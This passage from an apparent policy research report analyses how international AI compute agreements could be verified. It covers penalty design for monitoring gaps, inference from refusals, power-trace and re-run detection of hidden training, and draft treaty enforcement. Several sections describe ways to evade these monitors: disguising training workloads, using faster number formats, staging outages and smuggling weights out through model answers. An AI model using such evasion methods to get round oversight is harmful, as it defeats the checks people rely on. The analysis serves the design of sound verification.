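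If a party is certain to comply, every alarm about it is false. An inspector who dislikes false alarms would then rather not verify, but once the inspector stops, the party has every reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that full compliance therefore cannot last if the inspector is free to decide each time whether to verify, but it can last if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces the alarm threshold in advance. The best threshold is the one with the lowest false-alarm rate at which the party still prefers to comply.

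So the better a compute agreement works, the larger the share of its verification gaps that are innocent. Governments asked to penalize a friendly state for an outage would know this and be tempted to waive the penalty, as the IAEA's Board was with South Korea. A penalty that they can waive afterwards deters little, which supports Daley and Goldschmidt's argument for settling consequences in advance. The parties should also not describe the penalty as a punishment for cheating, because most states that incur it will not have cheated.

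### How large a penalty for a gap has to be

Suppose a proven violation costs a party $F$, and working monitors detect a violation with probability $q$. A cheater who leaves the monitors running can expect to lose $qF$. One who disables them loses only $f$, the penalty for a gap, provided the gap hides everything. Disabling the monitors is therefore the cheaper choice unless

$$f \ge qF.$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $F = 100$, the gap penalty must be at least 80. The minimum is lower when monitoring is weaker, because cheaters have less reason to switch off a camera that would probably miss them.

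The inequality only removes the incentive to break the monitors. To deter the violation itself, the expected loss has to exceed the gain whether or not the government breaks the monitors. A government that valued a forbidden model at 90 would still train it if the expected loss was 80 either way.

Honest parties pay for the deterrent as well. If a site suffers an accidental gap with probability 0.02 a quarter, its average cost is

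$$0.02 \times 80 = 1.6\ \text{a quarter}.$$

That may look tolerable for one site, but a country with 200 monitored sites would have four gaps a quarter. If the penalty applies to each site separately, the country's penalties would total 320 a quarter, more than three times the penalty for a proven violation.

Duplicate equipment is the obvious remedy. If each site has two independent monitoring channels and only the loss of both counts as a gap, the probability of an accidental gap at a site falls to $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ per quarter and the average cost falls to 0.032 per quarter. The country with 200 sites would then have an accidental gap about once every three years.

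As with the IAEA's paired seals and cameras, this holds only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one in ten failures of each channel comes from something that stops both, such as a power cut. The probability of losing both is then about

$$0.002 + 0.018^2 \approx 0.0023,$$

and the average cost is 0.19 a quarter, almost six times the figure for independent channels. A third channel exposed to the same power cuts would only reduce it to 0.16, so a separate power supply would be a better purchase. If the two channels always fail together, the cost is back to 1.6. The calculation also covers accidents only, since a saboteur can simply disable both.

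Other sources of information lower the gap penalty the agreement needs. If whistleblowers or national intelligence would still expose a violation with probability $r$ during a gap, the party faces an expected penalty of $rF$ on top of the gap penalty, and the condition becomes $f \ge (q-r)F$. With $r = 0.3$, a gap penalty of 50 is enough.

A cheater also compares causing a gap with other ways of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational violator goes where the risk of detection is lowest. Suppose a secret data centre would escape detection 70 per cent of the time, so that using it carries an expected penalty of 30, leaving aside the cost of building it. Raising the gap penalty from 30 to 80 would then send cheaters to the secret site without deterring them, while honest parties would face a larger penalty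 for every outage. A very high gap penalty makes sense only if inspectors are also good at finding secret sites.

The agreement could instead penalize only those gaps that investigators judge deliberate. Suppose they recognize half of all sabotage and mistake 5 per cent of accidents for it. To keep the same deterrent, the penalty must double to 160, but honest sites now pay it far less often:

$$0.02 \times 0.05 \times 160 = 0.16\ \text{a quarter},$$

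a tenth of the original cost. Investigation is useful to the extent that it catches saboteurs more often than it blames the innocent. The awkward part is that sabotage would cost more than the violation it was meant to hide, and governments may not be willing to impose such a penalty.

### Why gaps become more dangerous over time

The tolerable length of a gap can also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused frontier AI development, one about six months behind the other. Either country can secretly resume, but if the other finds out in time, it resumes too, and the two are racing again.

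In Gan's example, a country values cooperation at 2.5, an undetected advance at 3.2 and a race at 1.0. It complies if the probability of timely detection is at least

$$\frac{3.2 - 2.5}{3.2 - 1.0} \approx 32\ \text{per cent}.$$

This is surprisingly low, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring. An agreement can therefore deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes but protect poorly against one that doesn't.

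Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time. The lagging country could catch up in 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, but in only 7.1 months if it started a year and a half later. By then, monitoring has to be about 70 per cent more intensive to keep the chance of detection at 32 per cent. At Gan's assumed unit cost, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after month 18.9. Halving the unit cost delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

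An outage uses up some of the time the other side has left to respond. On Gan's numbers, a cheater that arranged a three-month outage at the start would reduce the chance of timely detection from 32 to 25 per cent. After a year and a half, the same outage would reduce it to 20 per cent. A rule that allowed outages of a fixed length throughout an agreement would therefore become more lenient every year.

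Gan also assumes that every finding is true. Without false alarms, the only downside of more monitoring for honest countries is the money spent on it, so the model cannot be used to determine how strictly inspectors should treat an unexplained gap.

### What a gap says about guilt

A penalty can deter sabotage without anyone deciding whether a particular party cheated. But after a gap in verification, governments will ask whether the party cheated, and Bayes' rule gives the probability if they can supply the inputs. Suppose that 5 per cent of parties cheat, and that over a little more than a year, 60 per cent of cheating parties and 10 per cent of honest ones have a gap. An accident rate of 2 per cent a quarter would produce about that share of gaps among honest parties.

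Of 1,000 parties, 50 cheat and 30 of those have a gap. The other 950 are honest, and 95 of those have one. The probability that a party with a gap is cheating is therefore

$$\frac{30}{30 + 95} = 24\ \text{per cent}.$$

A gap makes cheating almost five times as likely as before, yet three out of four parties accused on this evidence would be innocent.

A second, independent gap raises the probability to about 65 per cent. A refusal is stronger evidence than an accident if honest parties seldom refuse. If they do so only 1 per cent of the time, and cheaters still 60 per cent, one refusal raises the probability to about 76 per cent. All this depends on how much cheating there was to begin with:

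| Share of parties that cheat | After one gap | After two independent gaps | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 27% | 38% |
| 5% | 24% | 65% | 76% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 94% |

Carlson proposes judging nuclear cases on the balance of probabilities. By that standard, a single refusal would be enough to find a party guilty if 5 per cent of parties cheat, but not if 1 per cent do. Two governments that agree on how often honest states refuse could still reach opposite verdicts on the same refusal if they began with different estimates of how likely the state was to cheat.

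Two gaps at the same site are often not independent. If a site has a bad power supply, its first outage makes a second one likely even if the operator is honest. Suppose that, after one gap, 50 per cent of honest sites and 60 per cent of cheating sites have another. The second gap then raises the probability that the site is cheating only from 24 to about 27 per cent. Before counting the second gap as new evidence, inspectors would need to know whether the operator had repaired the first fault.

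Cheaters can also adapt to how inspectors interpret the evidence. If the agreement treats a refusal as near-proof of guilt and an outage as bad luck, a cheater will stage an outage instead of refusing. That raises the 60 per cent for outages and lowers the 60 per cent for refusals, so the figures that justified the rule no longer hold. A rule that treats refusals more harshly therefore needs a way to investigate supposed accidents.

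All the inputs in these examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them. No monitoring system of this kind has run between rival states, so the detection probability $q$ is unknown. The penalty $F$ for a proven violation depends on what other governments would do, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response to a detected violation would be enough to deter one. Nobody knows what share of parties would cheat, how often cheaters would cause a gap, how often honest states would refuse access, or how well investigators could recognize sabotage. The main exception is the rate of accidental gaps, at least part of which can be estimated from the failure rates operators have published for AI chips.

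### Whether silence should count as bad news

One argument from economics supports a much harsher reading of refusal. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who knows a product's quality and can withhold information but cannot lie. The buyer should assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

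Suppose four countries have used 20, 60, 95 and 130 per cent of their permitted computing, and each can prove its figure. If all stay silent, outsiders can only assume the average, about 76 per cent. The countries at 20 and 60 per cent look worse than they are, so they publish. The average of the other two is then 112.5 per cent, which suggests a violation, so the country at 95 per cent publishes too. Only the violator still has a reason to stay silent, so outsiders can infer that it exceeded its limit. Economists call this unravelling. If inspections worked the same way, outsiders could treat a refusal as proof of a violation.

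Milgrom's result requires that the salesman loses nothing by disclosing and that the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. Both conditions can fail in a data centre. If an outage destroys the logs, an honest operator has nothing to disclose, and inspectors may be unable to tell it apart from an operator that is hiding its logs. An honest operator that has its logs may still want to withhold them to protect military work or its customers' data. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) gives a similar explanation for why company managers reveal some of what they know and withhold the rest.

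Silence is weaker evidence of cheating if even a few honest parties have secrets to keep. Suppose again that 5 per cent of parties cheat and that all of them stay silent. If no honest party stays silent, silence proves cheating. If 1 per cent of honest parties stay silent, the probability that a silent party is cheating is 84 per cent. It falls to 34 per cent if 10 per cent of honest parties stay silent, and to 15 per cent if 30 per cent do.

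A strong argument for managed access, apart from fairness to honest states, is that it makes a refusal better evidence of cheating. If inspectors offer to cover screens, stay out of certain rooms and keep customers' names confidential, fewer honest parties have a reason to refuse. If 5 per cent of parties cheat and 60 per cent of cheaters refuse, lowering the refusal rate among honest parties from 10 to 1 per cent raises the probability that a party that refuses is cheating from 24 to 76 per cent.

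Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better. Inspectors who have time to check only a small sample of logs should therefore choose the sample themselves.

People do not always draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders tended to disclose favourable information and withhold the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of what was withheld. Governments could make this mistake with a friendly state, although the American and British governments were too suspicious of Iraq's silence.

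### Why an innocent state may want to be doubted

A state may also refuse inspectors to hide the fact that it is innocent. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, give the example of Saddam Hussein, who thought that revealing Iraq's lack of weapons would encourage its enemies to attack. In their model, a small power decides whether to try to build advanced weapons and whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack.

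Some leaders of the big power would attack in any case and some never would. Others are opportunists, who attack if they know that the small power is unarmed but usually not if they know that it is armed. An unarmed state therefore wants to leave them in doubt. An armed state has a reason to show its weapons, as in Milgrom's argument, because this would usually deter opportunists. But there is a small chance that its leader would share the weapons with terrorists, and displaying them openly could make the big power suspect this and attack. So both armed and unarmed states may refuse inspection, and if all of them do, a refusal carries no information about whether a state has weapons.

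Doubt can also reduce the number of states that arm. To take invented numbers, suppose an attack costs the small power 100, weapons would reduce that to 50, and a weapons programme costs 10 and succeeds half the time. If inspectors reveal everything, the big power attacks an unarmed state with probability 70 per cent and an armed one with probability 10 per cent. Weapons then reduce the expected loss from 70 to 5, and the programme is worth

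$$0.5 \times (70 - 5) = 32.5,$$

far more than it costs. Without inspections, the big power attacks with the same probability whether or not the state is armed. Weapons only soften the blow, and the programme is worth $0.5 \times 50 = 25$ times the probability of attack. It pays only if that probability is above 40 per cent.

Baliga and Sjöström do not conclude that inspections are generally harmful, because in their model ambiguity helps the big power, whatever kind of leader it has, only when weapons are neither very expensive nor very cheap. If weapons are expensive enough, the small power would not build them even under full inspection, so ambiguity brings the big power no benefit. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and opportunistic leaders of the big power, at least, would rather know whether it has. Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to mistakenly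 attack a state that turns out to be armed.

The model leaves out treaties and any penalty for refusing inspection, so it cannot show how large a penalty would outweigh the benefit of keeping rivals in doubt. It also concerns weapons that protect a state under attack, and an AI system may or may not do that. But a government far behind in AI could have a similar reason to keep inspectors out, if it feared that their reports would reveal its weakness to a rival. In the model, revealing weakness is dangerous because the big power cannot commit to leaving a state alone once it knows the state is unarmed. Inspectors could reduce that danger by telling other governments only whether a party had stayed within the limit, not its actual totals.

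## How often monitoring of AI computing would fail by accident

The models of inspection require a figure for how often honest sites lose their monitoring. Nobody has measured this directly, because most of the equipment does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They would need special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre, checked by every side, where computers could examine secret material without revealing it. For now, estimates have to come from laboratory tests and the failure rates of ordinary AI hardware.

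### What each layer records

Chip inventories are the easiest records to correct, because inspectors can recount the chips. Errors occur when a technician replaces a faulty chip and notes the wrong serial number, or sends a batch back to the manufacturer without reporting it. A recount doesn't show what the chips were used for in the meantime, or whether some were moved to another building for a month.

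Cameras on the doors and seals on the server racks are meant to cover that month. They fail in data centres for the same reasons as in nuclear stores, and a recount again repairs only part of the loss. But they are already available. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspections could start immediately, with security cameras to confirm that chips stay in place, while the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of development.

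Attestations are signed reports that could show what software a chip loaded and ran. They rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and on a secret key that the chip uses to sign the reports. Even if its operator is complying, a chip might stop reporting because its firmware crashed or because a repair replaced the part that held the key. An update might also change the software so that it no longer matches what inspectors expect. If the chip kept signed logs, the operator can hand them over later, but otherwise nobody can recreate the missing records.

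Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of these security features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot of confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. One proposed design adds an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A false alarm would then destroy an honest operator's chip and any evidence stored on it.

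Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared job. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips. If a tap's storage fills up or its cable fails, the traffic it missed is lost. A cruder alternative would limit how much data can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a text model for users, but the groups could not efficiently train one together. A limit imposed by the cabling would keep working while the logging is down. Inspectors could examine the cables afterwards, but they would need seals to show that no one had rewired them and then restored the original layout.

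Power meters show how hard the chips worked and how that varied over time. The meters are ordinary equipment, but the methods for recognising a workload from their readings are still experimental. If a meter fails, the missed readings can't be taken later, although the electricity supplier may have a rough record of the total electricity used.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can cover a week in which every instrument failed. Baker and colleagues think these methods could give some assurance with little preparation, but the amount depends on how many people a violation would require and how loyal they are. Honest staff can also give poor evidence, because they may forget, change jobs, or never have known what a customer was running.

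The remaining method is to re-run samples of the declared work, which is also the main way to fill a gap in the other records. Re-running them requires saved files from the job and computers that both sides trust, and such computers don't exist yet.

### Tests of power measurement

Four studies from 2026 tried to detect training from power readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, disguising training as something else in 421 of them. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so inspectors could rely on them only if the hardware prevented tampering.

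In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer version of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, using 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and another 680 of disguised training.

Both studies taught a classifier to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a detector to recognize only the operator's declared work and flag everything else, so inspectors would not have to anticipate every way of disguising undeclared work. Kimpson tested it on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model.

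A treaty inspector would more likely have a meter on the power supply to a whole building. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, and the building's power use rises and falls as they switch. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pattern in simulated data.

| Study | Errors on ordinary work | Training detected |
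|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 3.06% of other runs flagged as training | 98.9% of training runs; 43–87% accuracy on the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 3% of recordings put in the wrong class | At least 99% for three of four disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | 1% of five-minute windows, by design | At least 96% of windows without a disguise; 27% with the best disguise |

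These results are encouraging, but error rates in a working data centre would probably be higher. Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings, which came from the same type of chip. The version trained to resist disguises gave the label "training" to every recording of a model processing its users' prompts. The ordinary version mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of those recordings, but it missed one of the hidden training runs entirely.

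Kimpson's own method depends on a good baseline recording of the declared work. With a short baseline from a single day, the detector flagged 29 per cent of the same honest work on other days. If the baseline lacks some honest workload, the detector raises alarms almost constantly while that workload runs, and inspectors would notice the problem. If the baseline contains hidden training, the detector can miss further training. Inspectors would therefore need to test it regularly with work they know to be training.

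Some honest work also produces whole-building power readings that resemble those from training. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk evaluations of a model and groups of servers that only process prompts, both of which can repeat in a similar rhythm. An alarm shows only that the power readings do not fit the declared work, so Kimpson and colleagues compare it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards.

### Why honest re-runs give different answers

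Re-running is not simple, because computers do not always give the same answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and produced 80 different outputs. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

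The method feeds the operator's finished output back through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). The verifier then checks whether each token (a word or part of a word) matches the one the trusted copy would have chosen. Over 98 per cent usually do. For the others, the method measures how far the operator's token was from the verifier's, and averages this over many tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a few hundred tokens were enough to detect a swap to a heavily compressed version of the model, while subtler changes took thousands.

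Differences in hardware and software make it harder to tell honest operation from a fault. In one model, honest use of a common software package produced deviations about as large as those from one of the faults the test was meant to catch. An agreement would have to list the accepted combinations of hardware and software, and an operator who installed an unlisted update could fail the check without cheating.

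The rule for triggering an alarm matters at least as much as the measurement. In Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, between 41 and 87 per cent of honest responses, depending on the model, differed from the re-run in at least one token. An existing rule that triggers an alarm at the first dangerous-looking token flagged nearly every honest series of 250 responses. The paper's new method starts each series with a score of 1, raises it when suspicious differences are more frequent than in a trusted sample, lowers it when they are not, and triggers an alarm at 200. For each of the four models, it flagged none of 1,000 honest series. Its chance of ever triggering a false alarm is provably at most 1 per cent, but only while the model, the software and the mix of requests stay the same as in the trusted sample.

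For training runs, the evidence comes from much smaller models. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer save the model's state at the start and end of each short stretch of training and register a cryptographic fingerprint of the files. A verifier later picks some stretches at random and repeats them. If a share $s$ of the stretches is fake and the verifier checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is at least

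$$1 - (1-s)^k.$$

If 10 per cent of the items are fake, 22 spot checks have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. Spot checks combined with statistical tests rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest training runs, but the models had at most 500,000 parameters, roughly a million times fewer than frontier models. The spot checks took little compute, but the verifier also did a complete training run for comparison, which would take far too much compute for a frontier model.

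Missing files can also cause accidental failures. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a similar check for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which fails if a record or saved state is missing. An honest operator whose disk broke would get the same result as one who deleted the evidence.

### Rare violations and frequent faults

A classifier with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Training made up about three in five of Rahman and Tajdari's runs, but hidden training would be much less common in a country that mostly complied. Suppose it accounts for 100 of 100,000 jobs. At their error rates, the classifier would flag 99 of the 100 and about 3,060 other jobs, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

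Scale has a similar effect. The one false alarm in 8.8 hours came from a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This figure is very rough because it rests on one alarm, which occurred while the chip was idle. Kimpson recorded no false alarms while the chip was generating text for users, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour, too short to rule out a rate of six an hour.

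Pooling evidence over time also greatly reduces false alarms. If a building's meter gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute windows, a compliant site has about three a day and 200 sites have nearly 600. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into one running test, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated site-days, but detection took longer. Against the most effective disguise, the running test flagged 44 per cent of hidden training runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day.

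Equipment also breaks. Meta reported that a 2024 training run for its Llama 3 models had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have

$$\frac{419}{54} \times \frac{100{,}000}{16{,}384} \approx 47\ \text{a day},$$

or about 17,000 a year. This is a historical proxy from one company's hardware, and it counts interruptions to training, not failures of attestation. A crashed chip may leave the monitoring intact, and monitoring may fail while the chips run normally.

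Suppose that one interruption in 100 also stops some of the monitoring. The site then has about 170 accidental gaps in monitoring a year. If one site in 20 cheats and stages a single gap that year, inspectors checking all 20 sites would find one staged gap among about 3,400 accidental ones. The existence of a gap would be almost worthless as evidence of cheating, so inspectors would have to look at its size.

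### What a gap could hide

At the effective rate assumed earlier for the dark data centre, $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would reach $10^{24}$ operations in about seven hours and $10^{26}$ in about 29 days. The nuclear timeliness goals, by comparison, allow at least a month for detection.

A forbidden run of $10^{24}$ operations would take about 700,000 chip-hours. If a fault cuts off monitoring of an eight-chip server for three hours, the gap covers 24 chip-hours, or about one part in 29,000 of that run. The 170 innocent gaps a year, if all were this size, would cover about 4,100 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of the run. Even if all 17,000 interruptions cut off monitoring of a server for three hours, the total would be about 60 per cent. To hide the run, a cheater would have to disable monitoring of thousands of chips for hours, or cause far more small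 gaps than normal faults do. An annual allowance of unmonitored chip-hours could therefore excuse most accidents without leaving room for a large run. A seven-hour power cut across the whole site would still use up the allowance, and inspectors would have to investigate it.

These figures are upper limits, and other records may lower them. If attestation failed but a power meter kept running, low readings during the failure would rule out heavy computing. The meter helps less when readings are high, because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. Inspectors have to accept any total that the declared work could have used, so an operator who does that work with less energy can use the remainder for undeclared computing.

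*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work a power record could miss on A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. In the worst case, even a perfect record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. With the strictest additional checks, including re-running the declared work, it fell to 0.059. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s at their peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second each, the undetectable work would still reach $10^{24}$ operations in about two days. A power meter is therefore useful for showing that a site was idle, but it can't by itself show that a busy site did only its declared work.

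### Which gaps inspectors can close later

Suppose the operator of the dark data centre says that its 10,000 chips spent the nine days on a permitted training run. That run should have left saved states, a record of which data it used and in what order, and perhaps a finished model. Inspectors could re-run random stretches of it weeks later. If genuine declared work accounted for 90 per cent of the chip time, at most 10 per cent of the $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or $3 \times 10^{23}$, would remain unexplained. That is less than a third of the proposed limit, so the operator would have shown that no hidden run above the limit took place during the gap.

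This works only if the operator kept the files and a sealed device on site registered their fingerprints during the outage. Without those fingerprints, the work might come from another month or building. Inspectors also need to know how long the declared job should have taken, since an operator could do it quickly and claim it ran slowly. Baker and colleagues list estimating this time as an unsolved research problem.

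If the site served customers instead, as the operator in the original example claimed, inspectors could check a sample of the stored requests and answers. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the model can process all the words of a finished text at once. But the operator would need to have kept the customers' requests, the random seeds and the exact software version, and it may have deleted some of these to comply with privacy rules or during routine data cleanup.

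Re-running recorded computations cannot show that a model was not also doing something off the record. An unlogged conversation may leave no trace at the site once it is over. The amount of computing that matters may also be much smaller than for training. Baker and colleagues say it is not clear that a frontier model has to run on a large scale to be dangerous. They think only attestation and network taps might be able to verify rules on small deployments, because a small deployment needs few people and its power use could fall within a power meter's margin of error.

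The copying of a model's weights is the hardest loss to repair. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model elsewhere. A one-terabyte file, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, would take about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors who arrived later would find the original file still in place and every chip accounted for.

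Thieves could also hide the weights in a model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that re-checking those answers would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. That protects the weights only while the checks are running and the other ways of getting the weights out are blocked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests combining strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre with close monitoring of the building.

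The same outage can therefore be trivial under one rule and serious under another. If the network taps at a 10,000-chip site failed for 13 minutes, the site could perform only about 0.3 per cent of a forbidden training run in that time. But if the agreement also required that a certain model never leave the building, and nothing else limited outgoing traffic, inspectors might never again be able to confirm that the model had stayed there.

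## What draft AI agreements and current law say about failed verification

No government has yet had to respond to such an outage under an AI agreement, and early research on verification did not work out how one should. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compared ways of detecting violations but left enforcement to later work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also left out enforcement. Since then, researchers have drafted two full treaties and sketched several other systems. All of them give inspectors ways to check a data centre, but they are much vaguer about how to respond when a state prevents the check.

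### Two draft treaties

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 closely resembles *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both drafts are meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. The dark data centre's 10,000 chips could reach the limit on further training in about seven hours. Governments would have to report any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP before it starts. MIRI was still proposing the same thresholds in May 2026.

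Within 120 days, each party would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility and accept continuous on-site verification there. If the treaty's technical body judges that its methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" that nobody is using the chips for prohibited work, the "AI hardware must be powered off".

Like paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, this rule applies regardless of fault, so a power cut, a refusal and a missile strike would all have the same result. But the IAEA's Board may choose whether to report a state, whereas this rule requires a shutdown once officials judge the assurance insufficient. A one-hour network fault could close a data centre that hospitals depend on, unless the officials decided the remaining evidence was good enough. Neither draft sets a minimum length for a gap in verification or conditions for switching the chips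 back on.

The rule also applies only while verification is failing. If inspectors noticed on the first day that the data centre had stopped reporting, they could have it switched off before it completed a forbidden run. Once the data resumed, their methods would be working again, so they would have no grounds for a shutdown and would have to pursue the nine-day gap through the dispute procedure.

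Under that procedure, any party can raise a concern about "ambiguous situations". The other government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but a government could finish a forbidden run before it had to acknowledge the concern. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 1.2 days, or about 28 hours. They assume a faster number format and better use of the chips than the estimate of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in nine days does. They concede that five days may be too long. The government would have to shut down the chips before its explanation was due.

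Two less conspicuous clauses deal with uncertainty better. The first requires a chip factory that inspectors cannot monitor to stop production until they can. Such a rule would have limited the damage when inspectors could no longer monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops, because idle workshops would not have added to the number of machines they couldn't count. The second counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, so an operator can't explain missing chips by saying it threw them away. Under both clauses, the party that controls the equipment bears the burden of the uncertainty without being accused of anything.

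The drafts are weaker on refusal. Officials can deny permission for a run if a government withholds training data they need before approving it. This response is simple and proportionate, but it only helps with work that has not begun. For suspected sites, the treaty's executive council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit based on credible information about dangerous work. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may watch it and inspect people and vehicles that leave.

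Neither draft specifies what happens if the host refuses to let inspectors in. This is surprising because both expressly make mistreating whistleblowers a violation. Both also ban "deliberate concealment measures", but only those that impede satellites and other national intelligence methods, not inspectors.

A state that locked out inspectors would still be breaking its promise to admit them, so the council could find a violation. It could then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Whether the council would do any of this depends on who votes.

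| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | The United States and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Finding of a violation | Apparently consensus | Majority |
| Decisions of the technical body | Any council member can veto them | No single member has a veto |
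| Remote disabling of chips | Possible if "compliance cannot be verified" | Not mentioned |

Under the version by Scher and colleagues, China could block an inspection in China and a finding that it had refused one. Read literally, the text would also let it veto an order to switch off a Chinese data centre whose monitors had failed. The United States could do the same at home, so the strict shutdown rule would bind everyone except the two states that matter most. Majority voting would avoid this but let eight governments send inspectors into American or Chinese data centres, which neither country would easily accept.

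Under both drafts, the inspection team also needs the inspected state's approval. Officials would keep lists of approved inspectors, but a state could still withhold approval to delay a visit without openly refusing it.

### When the drafts allow force

Each state could also act without the council. Both drafts authorize "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, when there is "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

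The draft agreement does not specify whether a refused inspection or a data centre that can no longer be monitored counts as credible evidence. It presumes that unauthorized AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove motive. But the accuser would first have to show that the development took place, which a monitoring gap would hide.

This ambiguity is dangerous because a government that wanted to attack could treat missing information as evidence of a violation, as American and British leaders did with Iraq's missing records. Yet when cheating is rare, most parties with a gap in their records may well be innocent. The drafters could reduce the risk by adding one sentence stating that a gap or refusal alone never justifies force.

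Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. Both are discouraging for verification, because inspectors lost access in Iraq for years and have still not regained it in Iran. A strike on a data centre could also destroy the logs needed to check whether the suspicion behind it was correct.

A state that did not want inspectors could also withdraw, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over its larger chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions after it left. A government that was already turning inspectors away might not surrender its chips either, so Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut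 off the other's clusters with a built-in switch. Neither would need the other's cooperation to do this, but each would have to trust that neither its rival nor anyone who hacked its rival would use the switch.

### Agreed consequences and automatic triggers

Daley sketches a US–Chinese agreement under which national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to produce tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access if the evidence suggested a breach. Because the law would require the records themselves, the secretariat could establish that one was missing without showing what the chips had been doing.

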